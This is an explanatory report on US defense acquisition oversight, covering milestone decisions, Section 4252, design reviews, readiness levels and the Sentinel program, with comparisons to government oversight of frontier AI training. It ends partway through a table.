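# Staged design reviews in US defense acquisition and what they offer frontier AI oversight

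## Who buys, who builds and who decides in US weapons development

Defense acquisition is how the United States develops, buys and maintains its weapons. The Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War since 2025, pays private companies to do most of the designing and building. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that major programs now take over 12 years on average to deliver a first capability.

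Throughout those years, officials have to work out what a government can know about a dangerous technology while a private company is still building it. Governments now face the same question with advanced AI. To keep itself informed, DoD divides development into phases with a decision before each one, holds design reviews, makes companies hand over data and keeps its own staff close to the work. DoD is the customer for a missile and can write access into the contract, whereas AI companies mostly build with private money for the open market. Whether any of DoD's methods could help a government follow the training of a powerful AI model depends a good deal on that difference.

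### The parties

Suppose the Navy wants a missile that can hit ships at a longer range than anything it has. The company with the contract to develop it, called the contractor, employs the engineers, runs the test stands and hires subcontractors for parts such as the rocket motor and the seeker, the sensor that finds the target. The program office is the government team that manages this one weapon. The program manager leads that team, plans the program, prepares it for each decision and answers to an official who oversees a portfolio of programs. Congress turned that official's post into that of "portfolio acquisition executive" in a December 2025 law, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

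The milestone decision authority, not the contractor or the program manager, decides whether the missile enters its next phase. Boards and staff advise this official, whom the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.85, Major Capability Acquisition* (2020) calls the "sole and final decision authority". For the Navy missile, that person is by default the Navy's acquisition chief. The U.S. Code's *Milestone decision authority* section lets the Secretary of Defense appoint someone else on several grounds, including a large rise in unit cost and significant involvement of foreign partners.

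The Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Department of Defense's civilian headquarters, is above the Navy. Its under secretary for acquisition and sustainment makes the milestone decisions for one category of the largest programs. Its under secretary for research and engineering assesses the technical risk of those programs, under the department's *DoD Instruction 5000.02, Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020).

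Congress supplies the money and writes the acquisition statutes. It sees much less of the engineering than the program office does, though it regularly receives reports. Each year, within 45 days of the president's budget, the Secretary of Defense must send Congress the development and procurement schedule of every weapon for which DoD requests procurement funds, and the operational test results so far.

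### From a stated need to production

The missile begins as a document in which Navy staff describe the gap in range. A requirements authority validates the need through a process that DoD replaced in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. The milestone decision authority then holds a materiel development decision, the mandatory entry point to the acquisition system. In materiel solution analysis, the phase that usually follows, analysts compare ways of closing the gap, such as a new missile, a longer-range version of an old one, or perhaps a different weapon. The Navy also sets up the program office during this phase.

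Approval at Milestone A lets the program enter the technology maturation and risk reduction phase. Several companies normally compete in this phase, each building and testing the parts most likely to fail. A preliminary design review (PDR) takes place before the phase ends, unless the decision authority waives it. Reviewers judge whether the early design is sound enough for detailed design to begin. The Navy also has to settle its requirements before it invites bids for full development.

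Milestone B is the decision to enter engineering and manufacturing development, and it commits more development money than any earlier decision. The decision authority must first apply a test set by law. Approval formally starts the program and fixes its baseline, the approved description of what the missile should do, what it should cost and when it should arrive. The contractor then completes the detailed design, puts it through a critical design review (CDR) to determine whether it is ready for fabrication, and builds missiles to test.

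The missile enters production and deployment at Milestone C. The contractor first makes a small number of missiles, a step DoD calls low-rate initial production, and the Navy tests them under realistic conditions. Full-rate production requires a further decision. After that, the missile remains in operation and support until the Navy disposes of it.

The decision authority records each decision in a memorandum, often with the criteria for the next one. At Milestone A, for example, the official approves the conditions for leaving technology maturation and for entering full development. The contractor and program office therefore know the criteria for the next decision some years ahead, which makes it harder to invent a lenient standard after disappointing results.

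DoD changes the sequence for ships and spacecraft because building one only for testing would cost too much. The first one built serves as the test article and then enters service, and the decision authority may combine Milestones B and C. Approval to develop is then largely approval to build a ship or spacecraft that will enter service.

### Which programs get the full treatment

Only major defense acquisition programs go through the fullest version of this process. Under the U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* section, a program qualifies if the Secretary of Defense designates it or if DoD expects to spend more than $1 billion on research, development and testing or more than $4.5 billion on procurement (both in fiscal year 2024 dollars). The definition excludes highly sensitive classified programs.

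Congress set these figures in December 2025. The old ones were $300 million and $1.8 billion in 1990 dollars, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. DoD had been applying them as $525 million and $3.065 billion in 2020 dollars, so the increase is smaller than it looks, but fewer programs now meet the definition.

A program's route matters as well as its size. DoD has six acquisition pathways, three of which account for most weapons development:

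- The major capability pathway is the sequence of phases and milestones that the missile has just followed. DoD intends it for complex, military-unique systems.
- The middle tier is for speed. A rapid prototyping effort should field a working prototype within five years, and a rapid fielding effort should start producing proven technology within six months and finish within five years.
- The software pathway has small teams of developers, testers and users deliver software in repeated releases, with automated tools for building and testing it.

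The other three pathways cover urgent wartime needs, business systems and services. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances* list shows that the 2020 instruction on major capability acquisition is still in force, but the pathway it governs is less dominant than it was. Congress excludes middle-tier and software programs from the definition of a major program, whatever they cost. According to GAO, DoD plans to spend at least $49 billion on 23 of its most expensive middle-tier programs. A program above the major-program threshold needs written approval from an under secretary before it can use the middle-tier pathway.

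In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense told the department to prefer the software pathway for all software components of weapon systems, because a process designed around hardware had worked badly for software. This complicates applying milestone reviews to AI, since the staged reviews most often held up as a model for AI oversight come from the route that DoD is steering software away from.

### Technology readiness levels

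To judge whether a program is ready for its next phase, officials need a shared measure of how mature its technology is. DoD uses technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 to 9. The level rises as the developer demonstrates more complete hardware in more realistic conditions. The definitions in the table below follow GAO's version of the scale, and the examples describe the imaginary missile's seeker.

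| Level | What the developer has shown | The missile's seeker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic scientific principles | Papers on how ship hulls reflect a certain radar band |
| 2 | A practical application, still speculative | A written concept for a seeker that uses the band |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical function | Laboratory measurements that match the predicted reflections |
| 4 | Basic components working together in a laboratory | An antenna, receiver and processor on a bench |
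| 5 | Components working with realistic supporting parts in a simulated environment | The bench seeker tracks artificial echoes with sea noise added |
| 6 | A representative prototype in a relevant environment | A prototype seeker runs through a simulated attack under heat and vibration |
| 7 | A prototype near the planned system in an operational environment | The prototype guides a test missile toward a target hulk at sea |
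| 8 | The actual system, complete and qualified by test | The final seeker passes its development tests in the finished missile |
| 9 | The actual system in successful missions | Navy crews use the missile successfully in operational testing |

A missile's motor may be at readiness level 9 while its seeker is at 5, and the least mature critical part tends to set the schedule. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered the middle tier between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies, which makes the pathway's five-year limit harder to meet. GAO recommended that DoD require mature technologies at entry or develop the immature ones separately, and DoD agreed.

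The scale measures only how well a developer has demonstrated an intended function, so a high level does not guarantee safety. A seeker at level 9 may still steer toward a fishing boat in conditions that nobody tested.

### Knowing, permitting, checking and accepting

Government "oversight" of a weapon includes at least four different things, though people often speak of it as one. A single fault in the missile is enough to show how they differ.

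Suppose the casing of the rocket motor cracks during a test firing in extreme cold. The contractor sends its test report to the program office, and the engineers there learn about the crack. They now have insight, which means knowledge of the state of the work, with or without any power to change it. They may only be able to ask questions and warn their superiors.

Approval power is the authority to stop work or withhold permission for the next phase. It belongs to an official called the milestone decision authority, who can refuse to let production begin if the contractor has not fixed the casing by Milestone C.

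The contractor redesigns the casing and reports that it now survives the cold. Independent verification means that someone with no stake in the program's success gathers evidence on that claim or redoes the analysis. The Navy's operational test organization, for example, might fire several missiles that have spent a night in a freezing chamber. DoD also requires an independent technical risk assessment of each major program before Milestones A and B and before production. The Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* page describes this assessment as independent of both the program and the chain of command leading to the decision authority.

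At final acceptance, a government representative agrees that a finished missile conforms to the contract, and the government takes ownership. The contract is the standard, so a missile whose casing would crack in the Arctic can pass if the contract has no cold-weather requirement.

Each of these can exist without the others. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a senior DoD official, must report on whether a major weapon is effective, suitable and survivable before the program moves beyond low-rate production. But the report is only advisory, and the decision authority can proceed despite an unfavorable one. Conversely, an official with full power to refuse approval may have to rely entirely on the contractor's account of the evidence.

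### Why the right to look usually comes from the contract

A contractor controls its own drawings, test records and factory floor. In exchange for payment, it agrees to let the program office inspect work, attend reviews, receive particular documents and audit certain costs. The program office has no general right of access on the grounds that the product is dangerous or publicly funded. Statutes matter too, but many acquisition statutes place duties on DoD officials, specifying what they must establish before they approve something. Officials buy much of the information they need to meet those duties.

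While several companies are competing for the missile, the Navy can ask for generous access and expect to get it. Once one company has the contract and the Navy has no alternative supplier, the Navy must negotiate separately for each data set it forgot to request. This is one reason DoD tells program managers to consider data deliverables and license rights while they are still planning. Regulators of civil aircraft and nuclear power plants, by contrast, get their access from law, which applies even to companies that never sell the government anything.

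How the government pays also affects what it needs to see. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, it pays the contractor's "allowable, allocable, and reasonable" costs plus a profit, according to *Is This the End of Cost-Type Contracting*, a commentary by the law firm Blank Rome. Under a fixed-price contract, the parties agree on a price in advance and the contractor covers any overrun. If the missile's developer expects costs of $800 million and a profit of $60 million but spends $1 billion, the government pays $1.06 billion under cost reimbursement with a fixed fee. Under a fixed-price contract for $860 million, the government pays only that amount and the contractor loses $140 million.

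Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government has good reason to look at labor hours, supplier invoices and monthly progress, because it pays for each wasted week. It has much less reason to do so under a fixed price. But it still needs to know whether the missile works, and that need may be greater, since a contractor that is losing money is tempted to skimp on testing and keep quiet about problems.

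Cost reimbursement has long suited development work, where nobody can price the unknowns with confidence, but government support for it has varied. Congress required DoD to prefer fixed prices in 2017 defense legislation, DoD put the rule into effect in 2019, and Congress repealed it in the 2022 defense act (Jenner & Block, *The Fix Is In*). On April 30, 2026, President Trump ordered all agencies to treat fixed-price contracting as the "default and preferred method of procurement" (Greenberg Traurig, *Executive Order Directs Agencies to Default to Fixed-Price (and Performance-Based) Contracting*). Cost-type contracts are still appropriate in some circumstances, including the pre-production development of major systems, but the agency head or a delegate must approve them as exceptions (Fuentes, Roth and colleagues, 2026).

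A company that develops an AI model with its investors' money bears the whole cost, which no fixed-price contractor does. The government has no bill to check, so the argument for inspecting the company's work has to rest on the model's danger alone.

### How a company develops a frontier AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model trillions of small fragments of text and other data, called tokens, while software adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Pretraining takes weeks or months on thousands of specialized chips. Developers measure its scale as training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP),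 that the chips perform. For the most common designs, this is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At intervals the developer saves a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, mainly so that a hardware failure does not ruin the whole run. Testers can also examine checkpoints, which, unlike test missiles, are not destroyed by testing.

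In post-training, the next stage, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, on human or automated ratings of its answers, and on tasks such as programming problems where software can score the result. This turns a text predictor into an assistant or an agent that carries out long tasks, and it can change the model's abilities as well as its behavior. The developer can also go back to an earlier saved checkpoint and post-train it differently, so the stages are less firmly divided than a missile's. The company's staff often start using the model before any outsider has access, to write code, run experiments or help build the next model. If the company releases the model, it usually keeps the parameters on its servers, and customers send requests over the internet. Some developers publish the parameters instead, and then anyone with enough computing power can run the model or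 train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

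## Milestone decisions

A weapon contractor needs a milestone decision, the government's permission to enter the next phase of a program and commit the money for it. An AI company, by contrast, decides for itself when pretraining has finished and post-training can begin.

Milestone approval is separate from funding. Even if Congress has appropriated $300 million for the first year of the Navy missile's full development and the winning company has its engineers waiting, the program office cannot award the development contract until the milestone decision authority approves Milestone B. After the award, the contractor and its subcontractors quickly hire staff and order tooling, and the Navy starts planning its budgets and ships around the new missile. Refusing approval at the start costs far less than changing or canceling the program two years later. According to GAO, the Army expects to pay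 about $65 million just to end its contract for the M-10 Booker, an armored vehicle it has canceled.

### What the official must establish at Milestone B

Congress wrote the test for Milestone B into section 4252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. Before approving a major program, the decision authority must ensure that there is enough information to justify full development. The decision authority must also ensure that the trade-offs among cost, schedule, technical feasibility and performance leave the program affordable, both per missile and over its whole life. For the Navy missile, the Secretary of the Navy and the Chief of Naval Operations would have to agree with those trade-offs. The program also needs sound plans for reaching production.

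Section 4252 also lists fourteen factors that the official must confirm "were considered" in the decision. Many concern planning, such as whether DoD expects to have the funds, whether it has looked at commercial products, and how it will maintain the system. Four relate more directly to what the government knows about the technology and the contractor's work.

The first is that the program has had its preliminary design review, followed by a formal assessment or an equivalent.

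Another factor is that the program's technology "has been demonstrated in a relevant environment", which is level 6 on the readiness scale. GAO generally counts a technology as mature only at level 7, when a prototype has worked in an operational environment. A program can therefore meet the statutory factor while GAO still reports its technology as immature.

The Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation must agree to the cost estimates. The director leads a team of analysts who work in the Secretary of Defense's headquarters, not for the service that wants the weapon. Their independence can change how much a program budgets. The Air Force and the Secretary's office disagreed by $1.9 billion about the production cost of the Long Range Standoff weapon, a nuclear cruise missile. GAO reports that program officials now accept the headquarters' higher estimate as the right basis for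 their 2027 budget request.

The official must also consider whether DoD has planned "appropriate actions" to acquire the technical data it needs to support the program. Because this factor concerns only planning, a program can pass Milestone B even if DoD has bought none of that data.

When granting approval, the decision authority signs a written record confirming that he or she considered the factors, and keeps the evidence behind the decision. The defense committees in Congress must receive the record within 15 days. They can ask for an explanation or the underlying documents, which DoD must supply in unclassified form, with a classified annex if necessary. The program already has its approval by then, and section 4252 gives the committees no veto. But they can question the official in public, and Congress can cut the program's funding in the next budget.

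### When the facts change

Suppose that eight months after Milestone B, the processor in the missile's seeker turns out to overheat, and the only replacement is twice as heavy. The missile will fall short of its promised range. The program manager must tell the decision authority immediately, because section 4252 requires this for any change that alters the substantive basis of the approval or makes the program depart significantly from the material the authority relied on. The decision authority may then rescind Milestone B approval if it finds that the approval is no longer valid.

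The program manager has to judge whether a change is significant, and usually wants the program to continue. Section 4252 sets no percentage or other threshold for significance. It also puts the duty to report on the program manager, a government official, and not on the contractor. If the contractor's engineers know about the processor but the contract does not require them to report it, the program manager may have nothing to pass on.

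### From certification to consideration

Congress created this test in January 2006 in a stricter form. The decision authority had to certify a list of statements about the program, and by October the list had ten items. Congress rewrote the test in 2008 and added the duty to report changes and the power to rescind.

The Weapon Systems Acquisition Reform Act of 2009 made it harder for the official to rely on a program's own assurances. The certification now had to rest on a preliminary design review, an independent assessment of the technology, and cost estimates that the new cost director had accepted. The official could still waive requirements to meet critical national security objectives. But until the program fully satisfied the certification rules, DoD had to state prominently in its budget documents that it had not.

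Some softening came before the main change. In 2016, for example, Congress replaced a requirement that funding "is available" with one that it "is expected to be available". Then in December 2024, through section 807 of Public Law 118-159, it replaced certification altogether. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code set out the differences:

| | Before December 2024 | Since December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
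| The official's statement | Certifies or determines that the listed conditions hold | Confirms having considered the listed factors |
| Evidence on technology | An independent assessment | No particular source |
| Waiver | Available for critical national security objectives | No waiver procedure |
| Delegation | The official may not delegate the certification or the waiver | No such ban in section 4252 |
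| What Congress receives | A brief summary report | The signed record of the decision |

DoD still requires an independent technical risk assessment for major programs under a separate rule, so the official still has that evidence. The legal validity of the approval no longer depends on it. Older DoD guidance pages still include the certification text, and officials and journalists continue to speak of "certifying" a program at Milestone B.

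### Can the official approve an immature technology?

Suppose the missile's seeker has reached only level 5, so nobody has yet tested it under heat and vibration. The decision authority reads the technical assessment, acknowledges the gap in writing and approves Milestone B anyway, because an adversary's new ships will enter service within four years. Does the approval comply with section 4252?

There is a good argument that it does, because the official had to consider the factor and did so. Congress used the stronger verb "ensure" for sufficient information, affordable trade-offs and production plans, and could have used it for technology too. It also removed the word "certification" from the section's title. Even the loss of the waiver fits this reading, since an official who only has to weigh a factor has no requirement to waive.

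The opposing argument starts from Congress's wording of the factors, which describes things that have already happened, such as the program having received a review or the technology having been demonstrated. An official can hardly consider a demonstration that never took place. The written record must also confirm compliance with the list, and without a waiver there is no longer a lawful way around a missing item. Another factor is that the program complies with all relevant DoD policies, which may themselves require a certain level of maturity.

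The permissive reading is more convincing, because the strict one would mean that Congress removed the only way out for urgent programs in a rewrite that loosened most of the other requirements. Even on the permissive reading, the official must ensure that the information is sufficient, so approving a level 5 seeker after thorough bench tests would be much easier to defend than approving an untested one. The likely penalty for a poor decision is also political, because congressional committees will have a signed document showing what the official knew.

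Anyone drafting a similar rule for AI would face the same choice of verb. If the rule only requires an official to consider a model's results on a test of whether it helps users make biological weapons, the official can still approve a model that did badly.

### Sentinel

DoD took back an approval it had given the Air Force's Sentinel program. Northrop Grumman is developing Sentinel, an intercontinental ballistic missile, to replace the 50-year-old Minuteman III. The program also has to replace more than 600 facilities across five states, including silos and command bunkers, according to GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026). DoD approved Sentinel's Milestone B in September 2020, when the certification rule was still in force.

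In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that Sentinel had breached the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which tracks growth in a program's unit cost against its baseline. At the time, growth of 25 percent over the current baseline, or 50 percent over the original one, was a critical breach. The Secretary of Defense then had to end the program or certify, among other things, that it was essential to national security and that no cheaper alternative would do. If the Secretary certified the program, DoD had to restructure it and rescind its most recent milestone approval.

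In July 2024 DoD allowed Sentinel to continue, but the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment rescinded the program's Milestone B approval and baselines. The Air Force put the cost at $141 billion or more. Rosenberg's *LGM-35A Sentinel missile programme EMD certification revoked amid Nunn-McCurdy budget breach* gives the projected overrun as 81 percent, which implies an estimate of about $78 billion in 2020. Divided across the 659 missiles the Air Force plans to buy, the cost per missile rose from roughly $118 million to $214 million.

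Officials blame the construction work for most of this. The unit cost of a missile includes its share of the whole program's cost, including the silos. The Air Force had hoped to reuse much of the Minuteman infrastructure, but analysis showed that a lot of it was too old or too expensive to upgrade. In spring 2025 it decided to build 450 new silos instead. It may put up to 120 of them on land it does not yet own, according to *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026).

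The certification rule did not prevent any of this. In 2020 the decision authority had to certify more than an official does today, and still approved full development of a system whose largest construction problem the Air Force had not yet understood. A milestone test is only as good as the program's knowledge of its own risks, and a list of conditions about technology and funding may direct attention to the missile when the main problem is construction on the ground.

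Rescission did not stop the work either. William Bailey, then the Air Force's acting acquisition chief, said that "the work continues on the program" during the restructuring, as Defense Daily reported. Northrop Grumman has a cost-reimbursement contract with an incentive fee, so the government has kept paying for development through more than two years without a valid Milestone B. But rescission did reopen the plan, and the Air Force has been reworking requirements, the silo design, the software schedule and the flight tests. It now intends to launch the first five test missiles from a pad above ground, beginning in 2027, and to attempt the first launch from a silo in the spring of 2030.

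In February 2026 the Air Force announced that its Sentinel program would regain Milestone B by the end of the year and have a first capability in the early 2030s (U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence*). General Dale White, who oversees the program, told Breaking Defense that "we certainly have not lowered the bar" to meet the faster schedule. GAO's findings from the first half of 2026 make that claim hard to judge. The program had cut its list of critical technologies from 18 to 15, of which four were mature. It had written about 18 percent of its software and had no approved cybersecurity strategy. The silo and the launch control center were still in design, and GAO could not tell whether the 2024 cost and schedule estimates were reliable. New cost figures were still not ready in September, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*.

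On December 5, Wolfe (2026) reported in *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* that approval was close but had not yet come. The decision by Michael Duffey, DoD's acquisition chief, will be an important test of the 2024 wording. The program plans to mature most of its critical technologies in flight tests and full-system tests after Milestone B. Some may already have worked in a relevant environment, which is all the statutory factor describes. If others have not, Duffey will have to decide whether considering that fact is enough.

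### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

While the Air Force was restructuring Sentinel, DoD and Congress were changing the acquisition system. In April 2025 President Trump ordered DoD to plan an overhaul of acquisition, and the department published its plan that November. The U.S. Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* calls for officials to "accept more risk" and to replace a culture of compliance with one of "speed and execution". It targets the studies and checks that surround the Milestone B decision but leaves the test itself, which only Congress can change. DoD intends to have fewer managers overseeing tests and more people running them. It also wants to replace the analysis of alternatives, the study that compares ways of meeting a need, with experiments and demonstrations. Section 4252 already allows early experimentation with a combatant commander, who leads US forces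 in a region or for a type of mission, to replace the study.

The strategy also gives more power to portfolio acquisition executives, the program managers' superiors. They are to control their own teams of experts, move money between programs and adjust a system's features quickly. These powers affect what the milestone decision authority for a major program reviews, though they don't make the executive that authority. If the Navy missile cannot reach its required range, an executive might cut the requirement before the review. That could be a sensible trade for earlier delivery, but it could also let a failing design pass without any change to the hardware.

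Congress followed in December 2025 with the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. The act requires the Secretary of Defense to ensure that the acquisition system delivers capabilities "expeditiously" and to issue guidance for doing so. It also removed one outside check from the Milestone B factors. The decision authority no longer has to consider whether the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers from across the services, has done its work on the program, including an analysis of the operational requirements. That change left fourteen factors, though many accounts still say fifteen. The act also raised the cost thresholds for major programs, which may reduce review more, since section 4252 covers only those programs.

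DoD then changed Instruction 5000.02, its general rules for the six acquisition pathways, on April 8, 2026. AFACPO's *New DoWI 5000.02 incorporated into Modernization Process Model v26.04.17* tells acquisition staff that their process guide now reflects the change. A DoD instruction can move tasks between officials, but it cannot relieve the decision authority of a duty imposed by Congress. For a major program, the three things to ensure, the fourteen factors and the record to Congress still apply.

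### What middle-tier programs skip

A middle-tier program avoids most of these requirements because it has no Milestone A, B or C while it is on the pathway. A decision authority approves only the start of a rapid prototyping or rapid fielding effort. These efforts are not legally major programs, so nobody has to apply the Milestone B test to them, send the committees a record within 15 days or report changes under section 4252.

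A middle-tier program can join the major capability pathway later, at Milestone B if its prototype needs more development, or at Milestone C or afterwards if the design is ready to manufacture. The Army plans a late transfer for its Integrated Fires Protection Capability, a ground launcher for shooting down cruise missiles and drones. It built prototypes in the middle tier and originally planned to transfer the program in early 2025, at the start of production. In April 2025 it ordered a rapid fielding effort instead, partly to get launchers to US forces in South Korea sooner. It now expects the program to join the major capability pathway at full-rate production in late 2026, after going from prototype to early production on middle-tier approvals.

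Without Milestone B, a program has no fixed point at which the law requires an official to consider the state of its technology. The Army's XM30 infantry combat vehicle program did not identify its critical technologies until seven years after it entered the middle tier. The November 2025 strategy would restore some of this scrutiny by using technology maturation plans to guide and oversee middle-tier programs, while reducing their other reporting.

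### Speed and independent review

The reformers have a serious case. When a program takes 12 years, officials judge the design against a need described a decade earlier, and GAO agrees that fixing requirements so early can produce weapons that are obsolete by the time they are delivered. A portfolio executive can follow test results week by week, while an official at headquarters may study the program closely only when a milestone is due. Waiting for the headquarters official to catch up costs money and is sometimes dangerous. Because Sentinel is late, the Air Force may have to operate Minuteman III until 2050, 14 years longer than it planned.

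The argument for independent review is that people responsible for delivering a weapon are badly placed to judge whether it is ready, because they have often spent years on the program and their reputations depend on its schedule. The Air Force planned to approve initial production of the T-7A, a jet for training pilots, in April 2026 with limited test information. It expected to finish qualifying the escape system, which gets the pilot out of a failing aircraft, only after that decision. The people closest to the T-7A already knew about the missing tests, but an outside reviewer with no stake in the schedule could have asked whether keeping to it was worth the risk.

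GAO's evidence on why programs run late also weakens the case for delegation. Programs reported delays from immature technology, faulty software and poor test results, among other causes. Faster approval would not fix these problems, and could make them worse by letting a program commit to production sooner. Delegation makes most sense for decisions that a team can cheaply reverse, such as changing a test plan or dropping a minor feature. Milestone B is expensive to reverse, as Sentinel shows, so a second opinion from outside the program is most likely to be worth the delay there.

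## Preliminary and critical design reviews

The official who decides on Milestone B cannot read every drawing and analysis behind a missile, so they rely on engineers who have examined the design closely. The engineers do much of this work in the preliminary design review (PDR). After Milestone B, they examine the detailed design in the critical design review (CDR). Each review also fixes a description of the missile that nobody can then change informally.

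### Three baselines

Engineers call such a description a baseline. Besides the program baseline from Milestone B, the program keeps three technical baselines, each more detailed than the last:

- The functional baseline describes what the whole missile must do and how the program will verify it. The program fixes it at an earlier meeting, the system functional review.
- The allocated baseline divides those requirements among the missile's parts, defines how the parts connect, and specifies how to verify each one. The program fixes it at the PDR.
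- The product baseline describes the detailed design, including the physical characteristics of each part and the tests it must pass in production. The program fixes a first version at the CDR and later checks it against a missile from the production line.

For example, the functional baseline might limit the whole missile to 1,500 kg. The allocated baseline would give the guidance section 120 kg of that, and the product baseline would include a drawing of the section's housing that specifies the alloy and wall thickness. Reviewers at the CDR check that they can trace each requirement through all three baselines. Without that trace, an engineer who thins the housing to save weight may not know which requirement the original thickness was meant to meet.

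Until the CDR, the contractor can usually change details of its own design without asking. The Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (Instruction 5000.88, 2020) gives the program manager control of major changes once the system-level CDR is complete. The government generally waits to control the lower-level baselines until late in development, after the design has stabilized, according to *Systems Engineering Fundamentals*, an older textbook. Earlier control would require engineers to get permission for small changes, such as moving a bracket.

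The Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guidebook* (2022) warns that the program manager may take control of the design (the product baseline) without taking delivery of the full technical data. The government can then refuse changes to drawings without having its own copies of them.

### Which rules bind the program

Instruction 5000.88 requires the program manager to hold six system-level reviews, including the PDR and CDR, unless the official who approves the program's engineering plan waives one of them. The Department of War's *DoW Instructions* list showed no changes to the instruction as of September 2026, so the November 2020 version is still in force. That version predates the 2024 rewrite of the Milestone B test and still refers to certifications under the old section number.

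The guidebook describes how to run the reviews, but mostly in terms of what people "should" do. A program manager who holds a CDR with weak criteria may therefore only be ignoring advice, whereas one who skips it without a waiver breaks a DoD instruction. The guidebook is also partly out of date, since its PDR criteria still call for requirements validated under the process that DoD replaced in January 2026.

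### One review from start to finish

Preparation for the Navy missile's CDR starts years before the meeting. The lead systems engineer, who works for the program manager, writes a systems engineering plan that must include the conditions for starting each review (entry criteria) and for finishing it (exit criteria). The plan might require the contractor to complete 80 percent of the new drawings before the CDR starts, and to show that the design is at least 45 kg under the weight limit before the review ends.

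The program office cannot approve its own plan. For most major programs, including this one, the milestone decision authority or a delegate approves it. For programs whose milestones headquarters decides, the under secretary for research and engineering does. Under Instruction 5000.88, the plan must be approved before DoD requests bids for each major phase. DoD sends the plan to bidders with the request, so companies know the criteria when they price the work. Older guidance, still on the Defense Acquisition University's *Preliminary Design Review (PDR)* page, also required programs to write the PDR criteria by Milestone A. The 2022 guidebook no longer includes that deadline.

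The systems engineer can start from the standard for defense reviews published by the professional engineering association IEEE (2014), which gives entry, exit and success criteria for each review. A revised edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), had reached its final draft by March.

As the review date approaches, the systems engineer checks whether the contractor has met the entry criteria. The program must also have completed the earlier reviews and the tasks reviewers assigned in them. Staff of the Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), who monitor contractors' work for program offices, can compare the contractor's account with what they see at the plant. The contractor delivers the documents the contract requires, ideally early enough for government engineers to redo some of the calculations. If the documents arrive the night before, the engineers have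 little time to check them.

Before the system-level review, the contractor and program office review the motor, warhead, airframe and guidance section separately. Each of these incremental reviews should complete one area of the design. The system-level review covers how the parts work together, which no subsystem team can judge alone. For example, the motor team may change its casing to survive extreme cold, and the guidance team may change its section to keep the processor cool. Each team can show that its own change works without noticing that the two changes together make the missile too heavy. If the missile is too heavy, the program has to reopen an area it thought was finished.

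At the system-level meeting, the contractor's engineers present the design and answer questions. The guidebook suggests inviting DCMA, future users, the chief developmental tester, outside specialists and people from other programs that depend on the missile. The tester reports the test results so far and what testing remains. Reviewers who find a gap write a request for action or information. For example, a reviewer might ask the contractor to repeat a vibration analysis with the heavier processor. The systems engineer assigns each request to someone and tracks it until it is closed.

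A designated chair decides when the review is complete. According to the guidebook, the program must first meet all the criteria and close all action items, so the review often continues after the last day of the meeting. The military service chooses the chair and may choose the program manager, who knows the program well but also has the most to lose from a delay. The guidebook's intended remedy is for the program manager to include participants who are objective enough to apply the criteria.

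Instruction 5000.88 also requires each service's acquisition chief to bring an independent team into the review process. The chief approves the members, who must be free of organizational, professional and personal influence from the program office. The team reports critical problems directly to the chief, and the program manager has to correct them to the chief's satisfaction.

### What the reviewers expect to see

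The guidebook's suggested criteria for each review run to several pages. The main ones are:

| Evidence | At the PDR | At the CDR |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces | Documents that define the missile's connections to other systems and between its own parts | Complete interface descriptions within the detailed design |
| Failure analysis | An analysis of how each function could fail and how serious that would be | A completed failure analysis for the detailed design |
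| Software | A settled architecture, with every component defined and its requirements approved | Designs complete enough for coding, with planned functions that fit the schedule and staff |
| Testing | A draft test plan, with the resources each phase needs | Test results so far that agree with the design, and test resources available on time |
| Design detail | A complete preliminary design, with safety-critical items identified | 75 to 90 percent of drawings and software specifications, and 100 percent for critical items |
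| Manufacturing | Most processes defined | Controls on critical processes, and evidence that they can meet the tolerances |

The evidence for the preliminary design review (PDR) should also include hazard analyses. The guidebook mentions autonomy and artificial intelligence as subjects for these analyses, so a seeker that chooses among ships by itself would need one.

The CDR takes place before anyone expects a complete working missile, so the evidence consists of analysis, tests of individual parts and perhaps a prototype. A successful CDR therefore supports a prediction that the missile will work, and later reviews and tests establish whether it does.

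The percentage of drawings completed is the best-known CDR measure, and it is easy to misread. Suppose the missile needs 2,000 drawings, 1,500 of them unchanged from an older missile, and the contractor has finished 200 of the 500 new ones. It can truthfully report that 1,700 drawings, or 85 percent, are complete, although it has finished only 40 percent of the new ones. The guidebook therefore advises programs that modify an existing design to count only new and revised drawings. It also advises them to consider how complex and important the missing drawings are, since the last 20 percent may contain the hardest parts.

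Many contractors now design in three-dimensional digital models and either generate drawings from the model or do without them. The Department of War's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2026), an information sheet, promotes combining traditional engineering with digital models and data to inform decisions. Digital models change how reviewers work more than what they need to establish. Instruction 5000.88 requires the program manager to give the Secretary of Defense's headquarters staff access to the relevant models throughout the program. A government engineer with access to the model can add up the weight of the guidance section from its parts instead of accepting the figure on the contractor's chart.

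### Who checks the program's own review

The program manager runs the PDR and CDR, so the milestone decision authority also receives assessments from people outside the program office. For the Navy missile, the work divides as follows:

| Work | Who does it for the Navy missile | Who does it if headquarters makes the milestone decision | What requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
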